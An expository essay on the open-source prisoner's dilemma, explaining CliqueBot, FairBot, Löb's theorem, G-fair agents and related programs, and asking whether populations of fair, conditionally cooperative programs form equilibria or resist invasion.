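# Evolutionary Stability of Fair, Conditionally Cooperative Agents in the Open-Source Prisoner's Dilemma

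## The open-source prisoner's dilemma and the question about populations

In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, two computer programs receive each other's source code as input, and each then chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s because reading an opponent's code makes cooperation possible where standard game theory predicts none. Most of this work concerns a single meeting between two programs. Others can be modeled as a population in which programs meet in changing pairs and those that earn the most become more common. It is less settled whether programs that cooperate once they have verified that the other side will cooperate too would last in such a population, and whether they could take it over from small numbers.

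### Why defection wins when programs cannot read

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each pick one of two moves without knowing the other's choice. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) both use the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
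|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by one unit either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and the same holds for Column. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated. They end up worse off because a player who switches from cooperation to defection gains one unit but reduces the other player's payoff by two.

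Howard gives two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Defection also guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperation might yield nothing. The dominance argument is stronger than either of these, but it assumes that Column's move stays the same when Row's changes. This is true when the players cannot see each other. It may not hold when programs read each other, because changing Row's program changes what Column's program reads and so may change Column's move.

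### Programs that read each other

In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport suggested that two perfectly rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. This argument quickly leads to disputes about free will and backwards causation. Howard started from Rapoport's argument but avoided these disputes by replacing the players with programs. He took from the economist Ken Binmore the idea of letting each player see a complete encoding of the other.

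The simplest programs ignore their opponent's source code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects (the names come from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). A more complex program might simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains a simulation of the other, and neither program finishes.

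Howard's solution was a program he named MIRROR, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. R. P. McAfee had independently found the same program in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered only just before his own paper went to print.

Howard showed how a program can recognize an exact copy of itself without containing a full copy to compare against, which would have to contain a further copy, and so on. His program consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. To test an opponent, it checks that the opponent's first part matches the quoted text and that the rest is that text again, in quotation marks. Howard printed a working version in BASIC.

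He then imagined a tournament of five CliqueBots and five DefectBots in which everyone plays everyone else once. Each DefectBot plays nine games, all mutual defections, and scores 9 points. Each CliqueBot scores 2 points against each of its four copies and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13, so the CliqueBots win even though defection is the dominant move.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave this observation its general form. Let *p* be a list of programs, one for each player, and let *U*ᵢ(*p*) be player *i*'s expected payoff when those programs run. The list is a program equilibrium if no player *i* has another program *p*′ᵢ that would give

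*U*ᵢ(*p*′ᵢ, the others' programs unchanged) > *U*ᵢ(*p*).

This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose which program to submit. Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium. They cooperate with each other and earn 2 each. If one player submits any other text, the comparison fails and the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the deviator earns at most 1.

The inequality in the definition allows ties, so a pair of programs still counts as an equilibrium if a player could switch to another program and do equally well. Critch's stricter condition requires that any switch lower the payoff of the player who makes it. CliqueBot meets both conditions. The difference matters a great deal for programs that cooperate with a wider range of opponents, because selection does not act against a newcomer that only ties.

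Reading each other's code makes mutual cooperation possible for self-interested players, but mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that payoffs can arise in program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach them in the underlying game and each player gets at least the minimum the others can hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium because no program can earn more than 1 against a DefectBot.

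CliqueBot also has a practical flaw. If someone adds a comment to a copy's code, the original will defect against that copy, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces are enough, and Critch points out that a C++ version and a Python version would defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

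Howard suggested a partial repair, in which the program compares only the subroutines that the two sides use for the prisoner's dilemma. Another is to give the program a list of approved partners. Barasz and colleagues reject this second repair as brittle, because someone has to choose the partners in advance and the program does no reasoning of its own about which ones belong on the list.

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. A version that could run on a real machine searches only through proofs up to some maximum length *k*. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate when *k* is large enough, even if different people wrote them in different languages. If its proof system proves only truths, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

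### From two players to a population

Program equilibrium concerns a single player considering a change of program. Evolutionary game theory replaces that player with a large population, and the choice of a program with the growth and decline of types. In the prisoner's dilemma model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), individuals meet at random, so the chance of facing a given type equals that type's share of the population. Payoffs represent reproductive success, but the same mathematics also describes a population of software users who drop a program that earns little and copy one that earns more.

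The type that makes up nearly all of the population is the resident, and a rare type that enters it is a mutant. The usual description of what happens next is the replicator equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is its average payoff at the current mix of types, and *f̄* is the average payoff of the whole population. A type's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. With only two types, where *x* is the share of the first, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*₁ − *f*₂), so the direction of change depends only on which type earns more.

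In a population where a share *x* are CooperateBots and the rest are DefectBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 against its own kind and 0 against DefectBots, for an average of 2*x*. A DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBots and 1 against its own kind, for an average of 3*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + 2*x*. DefectBots earn 1 more at every mix, so the share of CooperateBots shrinks towards zero even if it starts at 99 per cent. Selection favours the strategy that earns more than its rivals, even when its spread lowers the population's average payoff, which here falls from nearly 2 to 1.

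Take two versions of CliqueBot, A and B, that differ only by one comment. If A has share *x* of the population, it earns 2*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*, while B earns 2 − *x*. The difference is 2*x* − 1, so A earns more than B when it holds more than half the population and less when it holds less than half. Whichever version starts in the majority takes over, even though both cooperate equally well, so this kind of stability has little to do with merit. At 99 per cent against 1 per cent, the payoffs are 1.99 and 1.01, and the minority version disappears. This fits Howard's remark that a small group invading a population of his self-recognising programs would do badly and die off.

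In the equation, a share that starts at zero stays at zero, so new types appear only when the modeller adds them. The equation also assumes that differences in reproduction come only from the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, show that if cooperators have a high enough growth rate apart from the game, they can coexist with defectors in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Among programs, the obvious difference outside the game puts conditional cooperators at a disadvantage, because searching through proofs takes computing time that DefectBot doesn't use. This disadvantage affects the outcome only if the modeller includes it in the payoffs.

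### The open problem

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) ask the question about populations explicitly in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and the second of their ten open problems is to find conditions under which a population containing DUPOCs will evolve into one where all agents "reward legible cooperation". Cooperation is legible when another program can verify it within that program's limit on proof length. They use "reward" to mean that an agent is G-fair, a condition from Critch's earlier work under which the agent cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates.

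Critch and colleagues write that "one can imagine" FairBots having a powerful effect on any population that contains them, and they give four reasons. First, FairBot is unexploitable, so it never receives the payoff of 0. Second, it cooperates with a very broad class of agents, including all those that are G-fair, provided the proof limits are large enough. Third, it gives its opponents a motive to be readable. Against FairBot, a program whose cooperation is easy to verify earns 2 and a defector earns 1, but a program that cooperates through code too tangled for the proof search to finish earns 0. Fourth, because FairBot cooperates with every agent that rewards legible cooperation, it gives agents a reason to reward legible cooperation themselves.

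That is a conjecture about incentives, and much more is needed to draw conclusions about evolution. Each of the four reasons describes what happens when some program meets a FairBot. If only one program in a thousand is a FairBot, such meetings are rare, and which strategies do well depends largely on the other 999. Even where FairBots are common, CooperateBot earns 2 against them, the same as another FairBot would, because it is about as legible as a program can be. The incentive therefore rewards legible cooperation but gives no extra reward for cooperating selectively. CooperateBot even satisfies G-fairness trivially, because it cooperates regardless of what has been proved. A population in which every agent is G-fair might therefore include many programs that a DefectBot could exploit.

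Open Problem 2 is easier to handle in parts. One part is whether FairBot is an equilibrium, meaning that a single player can't gain by submitting a different program when everyone else runs FairBot. Comparing payoffs against FairBot is enough to answer this, because a lone deviator meets only FairBot.

Resistance to invasion requires more than equilibrium, because mutants, however rare, sometimes meet one another. For example, a population of DefectBots is in equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against a DefectBot. But if a few CliqueBots with identical code arrive, they also earn 1 against the residents, and they earn 2 when they meet each other. They therefore do better on average than the residents, and their share of the population begins to grow. Biologists' standard criterion for a population that resists such invasions, the evolutionarily stable strategy, takes into account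 how mutants do against each other as well as against residents.

The remaining question is whether FairBots can spread from a small minority. A program that resists invaders when it is common may still fail to spread when it is rare. In the example above, each version of CliqueBot repels the other when it is the resident, so neither can grow from a minority against the other. Whether a rare type grows depends on which programs are already in the population, so a result about FairBots among DefectBots may not hold in a population that also contains CooperateBots. Critch and colleagues propose studying a mixture of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, which cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. They would like the payoffs to include a penalty for PrudentBot's additional proof search.

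## What makes an agent fair, and why fair agents cooperate

### FairBot and its limit on proof length

FairBot looks for its proofs in a formal proof system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Call the system S. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is powerful enough, because numbers can encode programs and statements about what programs do. FairBotₖ, the version with a limit of *k* characters, works as follows:

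1. It checks every string of up to *k* characters to see whether the string is a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with FairBotₖ.
2. If it finds such a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

The limit guarantees that the program finishes, but it also means that FairBotₖ can defect against an opponent that cooperates. If *k* is 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, because the statement it needs to prove is longer than ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, should be more than enough to prove how a constant program such as DefectBot behaves.

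FairBotₖ's move against DefectBot is easy to work out. The statement "DefectBot cooperates" is false, so if S proves only true statements, it has no proof of that statement of any length, and FairBotₖ defects. A second FairBot is much harder to analyse, because its move depends on whether it finds a proof that the first FairBot cooperates.

### Why most people expect two FairBots to defect

At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted that both would defect.

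The most common reason was an apparent infinite regress. Each FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the other cooperates. So the first would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and no such proof could fit into *k* characters. Both searches would fail, and both programs would defect by default.

The programs are deterministic and always finish, so the match can have only one outcome, but both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent. If a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs find it and cooperate, making the proven statement true. If no proof exists, both searches fail and both programs defect. Defection seems more likely because it is the default.

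A proof of cooperation can use general facts about what S can prove, so it doesn't have to follow the regress one level at a time.

### The argument from Löb's theorem

The argument uses two symbols that are easy to confuse. We write ⊢ φ to state, from outside the system S, that S proves the sentence φ. The sentence □φ is written in S's own language and expresses in arithmetic that a proof of φ exists, so S can use it as a step in its proofs.

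Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the argument in a very short form. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate", and ignore the limit on length for now. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. S can establish this just from the two programs' code, so

⊢ □φ → φ.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that whenever S proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. So S proves that both FairBots cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates.

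Löb's theorem implies that S can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □φ → φ just means that if φ is provable in S, then φ is true, and anyone who trusts S would accept that for every sentence. If φ is a contradiction, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The standard proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → φ, or in words, "if this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Logicians have a general method for constructing such sentences. The proof then has five steps:

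1. If S proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If S proves Ψ, it can check that proof, and so it also proves □Ψ. Combined with step 1, this gives a proof of φ. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so ⊢ □Ψ → □φ.
3. The FairBots' code gives ⊢ □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives ⊢ □Ψ → φ.
4. But □Ψ → φ is equivalent to Ψ, so S has now proved Ψ.
5. S can check this proof of Ψ too, so ⊢ □Ψ. By step 3, ⊢ φ.

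Only step 3 depends on the programs. The other steps are logic that would apply to any prediction that comes true once someone has proved it. Critch and colleagues mention the logician Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure that works only if the recipient believes in it and that, by the same theorem, must work.

The same argument can't show that both FairBots defect. It would need S to prove that if mutual defection is provable, then both defect. But FairBot only searches for proofs of cooperation, so a proof of defection doesn't trigger anything in its code. Getting from "S proves that they defect" to "S doesn't prove that they cooperate" requires assuming that S is consistent, which S can't prove. The outcome therefore depends on FairBot's rule of cooperating when it finds a proof of cooperation and defecting by default.

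Some readers will find the self-referring sentence unsatisfying, as Critch and colleagues themselves expected. *Is there only one FairBot?*, an online discussion of such programs, mentions an equivalent condition from James Payor that avoids it. Let *A* mean that the first program cooperates and *B* that the second does. Under Payor's condition, the first program cooperates exactly when S proves that a proof of *A* would lead to *B*:

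*A* ↔ □(□*A* → *B*), and likewise *B* ↔ □(□*B* → *A*).

Suppose S proves *B*. Then it also proves the weaker statement □*A* → *B*, so the first program cooperates. This shows that ⊢ □*B* → *A*. The second program cooperates because it has a proof of □*B* → *A*, and by symmetry the first cooperates too. We still need Löb's theorem to show that these programs behave the same way as FairBot.

### What changes when proofs have to be short

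The argument so far lets FairBot search forever. For a program with a limit, it isn't enough that a proof of cooperation exists, because the proof also has to fit into *k* characters. Critch showed that it does when *k* is large enough. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*[*k*] be a statement about a number *k*. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the bounded version of Löb's theorem is as follows. Suppose that, for all *k* above some number *k*₁,

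□ₙ *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*], where *n* = *f*(*k*),

and that S can prove this for all such *k* at once. Suppose also that the limit *f*(*k*) grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of *k*. Then there is a number *k*₂ such that S proves *p*[*k*] for all *k* above *k*₂. For FairBot, *p*[*k*] is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", and *f*(*k*) is simply *k*.

The proof of cooperation gets longer as *k* grows only because it has to include *k* written out. Writing a trillion takes 13 digits, and writing a trillion trillion takes only 25. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once *k* is large enough.

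How soon this happens depends on how long a proof S needs to verify one of its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assume that this length is proportional to the length of the proof being verified. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem about one specific system. It proves that the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first, and that this is still enough for the bounded theorem.

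A polynomial of degree 16 allows a very high threshold. If a step took (log₂ *k*)¹⁶ characters, it would fit into *k* characters only once *k* passed about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³². The polynomial is only an upper limit, so the shortest proof could be far shorter. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, and writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how large a *k* is enough, rather than only that some *k* is.

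Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The code has about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 deal with the resources needed to check proofs inside S. To trust the results, a reader has to inspect only ten definitions that they added to an existing logic library, because Lean verifies the rest.

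Theorems in Lean show that FairBotₖ cooperates with itself for all large enough *k*, and that no opponent can exploit it at any *k*. Duclaux and colleagues also studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and determined the outcomes of 69. They proved what the programs do because running the searches would take far too long.

Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They listed it as cooperating with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large enough *k* it defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, whatever the opponent does, so by Löb's theorem it does defect. Critch and colleagues had marked the exercise containing this mistake as easy, which suggests some caution about other outcomes that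 people have worked out by hand.

### G-fairness and robust cooperation

The argument for mutual cooperation uses only one fact about FairBot, which is that a short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation is sufficient for it to cooperate. Critch made this fact into a definition that covers many other programs. Let *A*ₖ be an agent with a parameter *k*, and let *G* be a function that increases with the length of the opponent's code. The agent is G-fair if, for every opponent Opp,

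⊢ □ₙ(Opp(*A*ₖ) = C) → *A*ₖ(Opp) = C, where *n* = *k* + *G*(length of Opp).

Here Opp(*A*ₖ) = C means that the opponent cooperates with the agent, and *A*ₖ(Opp) = C means that the agent cooperates with the opponent. If there is a proof of at most *n* characters that the opponent cooperates with the agent, the agent cooperates too. The ⊢ at the front means that S must be able to prove this about the agent.

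The limit includes *G* because a proof about a program has to describe that program. An agent with a fixed limit would fail to recognise a cooperator whose code takes too many characters to describe, however simple its behaviour. With *G*, the agent searches further when the opponent's code is longer. FairBotₖ is the case where *G* is zero, and Critch proved separately that it cooperates with itself.

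Critch's main result is that for any two G-fair agents *A* and *B*, there is a threshold *r* such that *A*ₘ and *B*ₙ cooperate with each other whenever their limits *m* and *n* are both above *r*. The proof follows the same pattern as for FairBot. If there were a short proof that both agents cooperate, each agent could use it to establish that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that they do cooperate.

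The theorem requires that S can express any computation, write large numbers compactly, and check its own proofs without making them too much longer. *G* must grow fast enough to leave room for proofs about long programs. Both agents must also rely on proofs in S, or at least S must be able to verify that they respond to such proofs in the right way.

The agents don't need to have the same author, programming language or parameter. In a population of CliqueBots, by contrast, adding a comment to some agents' code splits the population into two groups that defect against each other. If a population contains a finite number of kinds of G-fair agent, each pair of kinds has its own threshold, and all the agents cooperate with one another if their limits are above the highest threshold. Duclaux and colleagues report no Lean version of this theorem, so it rests on Critch's written proof.

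### When to cooperate and when not to

G-fairness specifies when an agent must cooperate but doesn't limit when else it may. CooperateBot is trivially G-fair for every choice of *G*, because the part of the formula above after the arrow is always true for CooperateBot and S can easily prove that it is.

Unexploitability is the opposite kind of condition, because it determines when an agent must not cooperate. FairBot meets it because it cooperates only after finding a proof, and DefectBot meets it because it never cooperates at all. The two properties are independent:

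| Program | G-fair | Unexploitable | Move against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defects |
| CliqueBot | No | Yes | Cooperates |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |

CliqueBot isn't G-fair because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is very easy to prove.

For the question about populations, a fair agent must cooperate with any opponent whose cooperation it can verify within its limit and defect against any opponent that defects. These requirements don't specify what it does when the opponent cooperates but the proof is too long to find. FairBot defects in this case, but another fair agent might not.

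FairBot isn't the only fair program, even among very simple ones. *Is there only one FairBot?* is about programs that search for proofs of any length and don't test how the opponent treats third parties. A commenter found that if such programs can check only what is provable, and not what is provable about provability, FairBot is the only one that is both unexploitable and cooperative with itself. This is no longer true if they can also check what is provable about provability. For example, a program that cooperates if S proves that S proves that its opponent cooperates is also unexploitable and cooperates with copies of itself, but PrudentBot defects against it while cooperating with FairBot. So two fair programs that do equally well against each other can still get different results against a third.

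### Cooperation that a program cannot verify

Some programs cooperate with FairBot even though FairBot may be unable to prove it within its limit. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is one specific other program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot isn't that program, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates with FairBot at every *k*.

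To cooperate in return, FairBot needs to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. This can be hard because a search can fail without there being any short proof that it fails. For example, a program might search for a proof, within *k* characters, that it will defect, and cooperate only if it finds one. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, the search fails and the program defects, but no proof within *k* characters shows that it defects. If every failed search of this size had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be such a proof.

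No one knows whether FairBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot or exploits it, because no one knows whether FairBot can find the proof it needs about CupodTrollBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if it can, S can prove in about *n* symbols that no proof of up to about *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians don't know whether such short proofs of consistency exist. The nine unsettled pairings in the Lean work all depend on questions of this kind.

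### CUPOD: cooperating by default

FairBot defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses this default. It searches for a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates if it doesn't find one. CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot, since it defects only when it has proved that its opponent defects and so never exploits anyone.

However, two CUPODs defect against each other when *k* is large. If there is a short proof that they defect, each finds it and defects, so, again by Löb's theorem, S can prove that they defect. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions that cooperate only because they can't predict each other's defection may start defecting once they open their inner workings to one another, and would do better to adopt policies like FairBot's first.

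CUPOD also shows why the definition of G-fairness requires a proof. Because CUPOD never exploits anyone, it cooperates whenever there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the implication in the definition is true. But S can't prove the implication in general, because S would have to rule out proving both that an opponent cooperates and that the same opponent defects, which amounts to proving its own consistency. If the definition required only that the implication be true, CUPOD would be G-fair and Critch's theorem would be false, because two CUPODs don't cooperate.

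Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, and Duclaux and colleagues proved this in 2026. The proof uses the fact that swapping C and D everywhere in FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had considered an argument from this symmetry but saw a gap in it, because the swap doesn't change the proof checker that both programs use. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system in which swapping the symbols for C and D turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length.

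Suppose FairBot meets CUPOD. If we apply the swap to both programs, every search succeeds or fails as before, and both moves are reversed. But the swap turns each program into the other, so this is the same match with the players listed in the opposite order. FairBot's original move must therefore be the reverse of CUPOD's, so exactly one of them cooperates. Since FairBot is unexploitable, CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects.

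With the payoffs used here, FairBot earns 3 and CUPOD earns 0. The result holds at every *k*, but only for proof systems with this symmetry. FairBot is therefore not fair in every everyday sense, since it exploits a program that would never exploit it. It does so because CUPOD's cooperation depends on its proof search failing, and FairBot has no short proof that the search fails.

### CIMCIC: proving a conditional

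FairBot tries to prove that its opponent cooperates. Another program tries to prove only the weaker claim that its opponent cooperates *if* the program itself does. Critch and colleagues call this program CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation".

CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its cooperation implies the opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, the opponent does too. It also responds to the same evidence as FairBot, because a proof that the opponent cooperates can be extended by a few lines to prove this implication. With a slightly higher limit on proof length, CIMCIC is therefore G-fair.

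Critch and colleagues proved that for large *k*, two CIMCICs cooperate rather than end up in a stand-off, with each prepared to cooperate if the other will. They proved the same for CIMCIC and FairBot. The argument applies the bounded version of Löb's theorem with *f*(*k*) set to half of *k*, which leaves the other half of the limit for the extra lines.

The outcome of CIMCIC against CUPOD is still unresolved. Critch and colleagues ruled out only the possibility that CUPOD exploits CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues showed that which of the other three outcomes occurs depends on whether certain proofs about failed searches fit within the limit.

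### Fair agents that simulate instead of proving

A program can also try to predict its opponent's move by simulating it. Two programs that always do this would simulate each other forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this problem, which he called the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates regardless of the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

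When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops at each level with probability ε. If ε is 0.05, it stops after 20 levels on average. The program at the last level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on back to the top. The chance that the chain never stops is zero, so both programs cooperate with probability 1.

The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. DefectBot therefore earns 3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average. With ε at 0.05, DefectBot earns 1.10 and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.95. Against the proof-based FairBot, DefectBot would earn 1. A program that cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot earns 2, so defecting earns more only if ε is greater than one half.

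Critch's theorem on G-fair agents doesn't cover the ε-grounded FairBot, because this program responds to what its opponent does, while G-fairness requires a response to what S can prove, and S can't always derive a statement from the fact that it is provable. The theorem therefore left open whether the two kinds of fair agent would cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022) showed that they do in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

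Let *E* mean that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and *F* that the proof-based FairBot does. If there is a proof of *E*, the proof-based FairBot finds it and cooperates, so ⊢ □*E* → *F*. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded one does too, either by chance or by copying, so ⊢ *F* → *E*. Together these give ⊢ □*E* → *E*, and by Löb's theorem S proves *E*. The proof-based FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so the ε-grounded one also cooperates.

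For CIMCIC the argument is even shorter and doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent will too, and this follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code. Oesterheld also found that PrudentBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot, provided PrudentBot's test for unconditional cooperators allows for occasional random cooperation.

Oesterheld's proofs mostly ignore the limit on proof length, so they don't give the size of *k* at which a real FairBot would start to cooperate with a simulator. They handle randomness by treating a program's random choices as a string of bits supplied as an extra input. S can then reason separately about the strings that lead to automatic cooperation and those that lead to a simulation.

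Proof-based agents can also randomize. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*, and then cooperates with probability *q*. For large *k* and *q* of at least one half, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.95, this lower bound is 0.90, and the probability is just over 0.90 if their random choices are independent.

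Programs built on quite different principles can therefore form a single cooperating group without any agreement between their authors. CliqueBot can't join the group because it defects against FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, and they defect against it, except that the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates at random.

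## Whether a population of fair agents is a Nash equilibrium

A lone deviator in a population of FairBots meets only FairBots. If *u*(*M*, *R*) is the payoff that program *M* earns against program *R*, the population is therefore a Nash equilibrium when

*u*(*M*, FairBot) ≤ *u*(FairBot, FairBot) for every program *M*.

### The proof and its assumptions

FairBot meets this condition, and the proof takes four steps:

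1. Two FairBots cooperate, so each resident earns 2.
2. FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the proof system S proves only truths, the opponent really does cooperate.
3. A deviator therefore never defects while FairBot cooperates, and this is the only outcome that would pay the deviator 3.
4. The other outcomes pay the deviator 2, 1 or 0, so it can't do better than the residents.

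Choosing a program at random doesn't help either, because an average of payoffs that are all at most 2 is also at most 2.

A FairBot cannot gain by changing its move at the last moment. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same time. Once one has finished its proof, its output cannot affect the other, so printing D instead of C would seem to raise its payoff from 2 to 3. But a program that prints D at that point is a different program from FairBot. Its opponent has read its code, finds no proof that it cooperates, and defects.

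Step 1 requires a high enough limit *k* on proof length. If *k* is 10, FairBot finds no proofs and defects against everyone. The population is still in equilibrium, but everyone earns 1. If a somewhat larger *k* allows a proof that CooperateBot cooperates but not a proof that two FairBots do, the residents earn 1 from each other while a lone CooperateBot earns 2 from them, so the population is not in equilibrium. Such values of *k* may well exist, because Critch expects the proof about CooperateBot to be very short and nobody has worked out how large *k* must be for two FairBots to cooperate.

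Step 2 requires a sound proof system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, and Oesterheld points out that proof-based programs using one would cooperate with every opponent, including DefectBot. If all programs finish running, consistency is enough for step 2. When an opponent defects, a record of its run can serve as a proof that it defects, though possibly an extremely long one. A system that also proved that the opponent cooperates would be inconsistent.

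Step 2 also assumes that the code FairBot reads is the code its opponent runs. A mutant that displayed FairBot's code while running DefectBot would earn 3. Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most prominent of several artificial features of this setting.

The proof counts only payoffs from the game. If searching for proofs reduced an agent's payoff even slightly, a population of FairBots would no longer be a Nash equilibrium, because CooperateBot gets the same 2 against FairBots without searching.

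### Why the equilibrium is weak

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every deviation lowers the deviator's payoff, and weak if some deviations leave it unchanged. The FairBot equilibrium is weak, while the CliqueBot equilibrium is strict. The table shows what a lone mutant earns in each population when *k* is large.

| Lone mutant | Payoff among FairBots | Payoff among CliqueBots |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the resident | 2 | 2 |
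| Resident's code plus a comment | 2 | 1 |
| CIMCIC | 2 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |

In a population of FairBots, any program whose cooperation is easy enough to verify earns the same as a resident. Two FairBots therefore fail Critch's stricter definition of program equilibrium, although Critch's paper presents such pairs as examples. By contrast, every program with different code loses at least 1 among CliqueBots.

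Improving FairBot's design can't remove the tie. Barasz and colleagues studied a class of programs, including FairBot and PrudentBot, whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. They showed that these programs, when they can search proofs of any length, treat two opponents alike if the opponents provably behave alike. Let *R* be such a program, and let *R*′ be the same program with an added comment. *R*′ makes the same move against *R* as *R* would, and *R* makes the same move against *R*′ as against a copy of itself. So *R*′ earns exactly what *R* earns, and only a program that discriminates between opponents by their text can be a strict equilibrium.

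The equilibrium is weak because fair agents cooperate with strangers. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, emphasise the benefit that their programs cooperate at a Nash equilibrium without prior coordination between the people who write them. But where payoffs tie, selection doesn't preserve the population's make-up, so it can drift.

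### Populations with several kinds of fair program

The proof extends to mixed populations. Suppose that any two residents cooperate, and that no program can earn more than 2 against any resident. If resident type *i* has share *x*ᵢ, every resident earns 2, while a mutant *M* earns

*x*₁*u*(*M*, 1) + *x*₂*u*(*M*, 2) + … ≤ 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + …) = 2.

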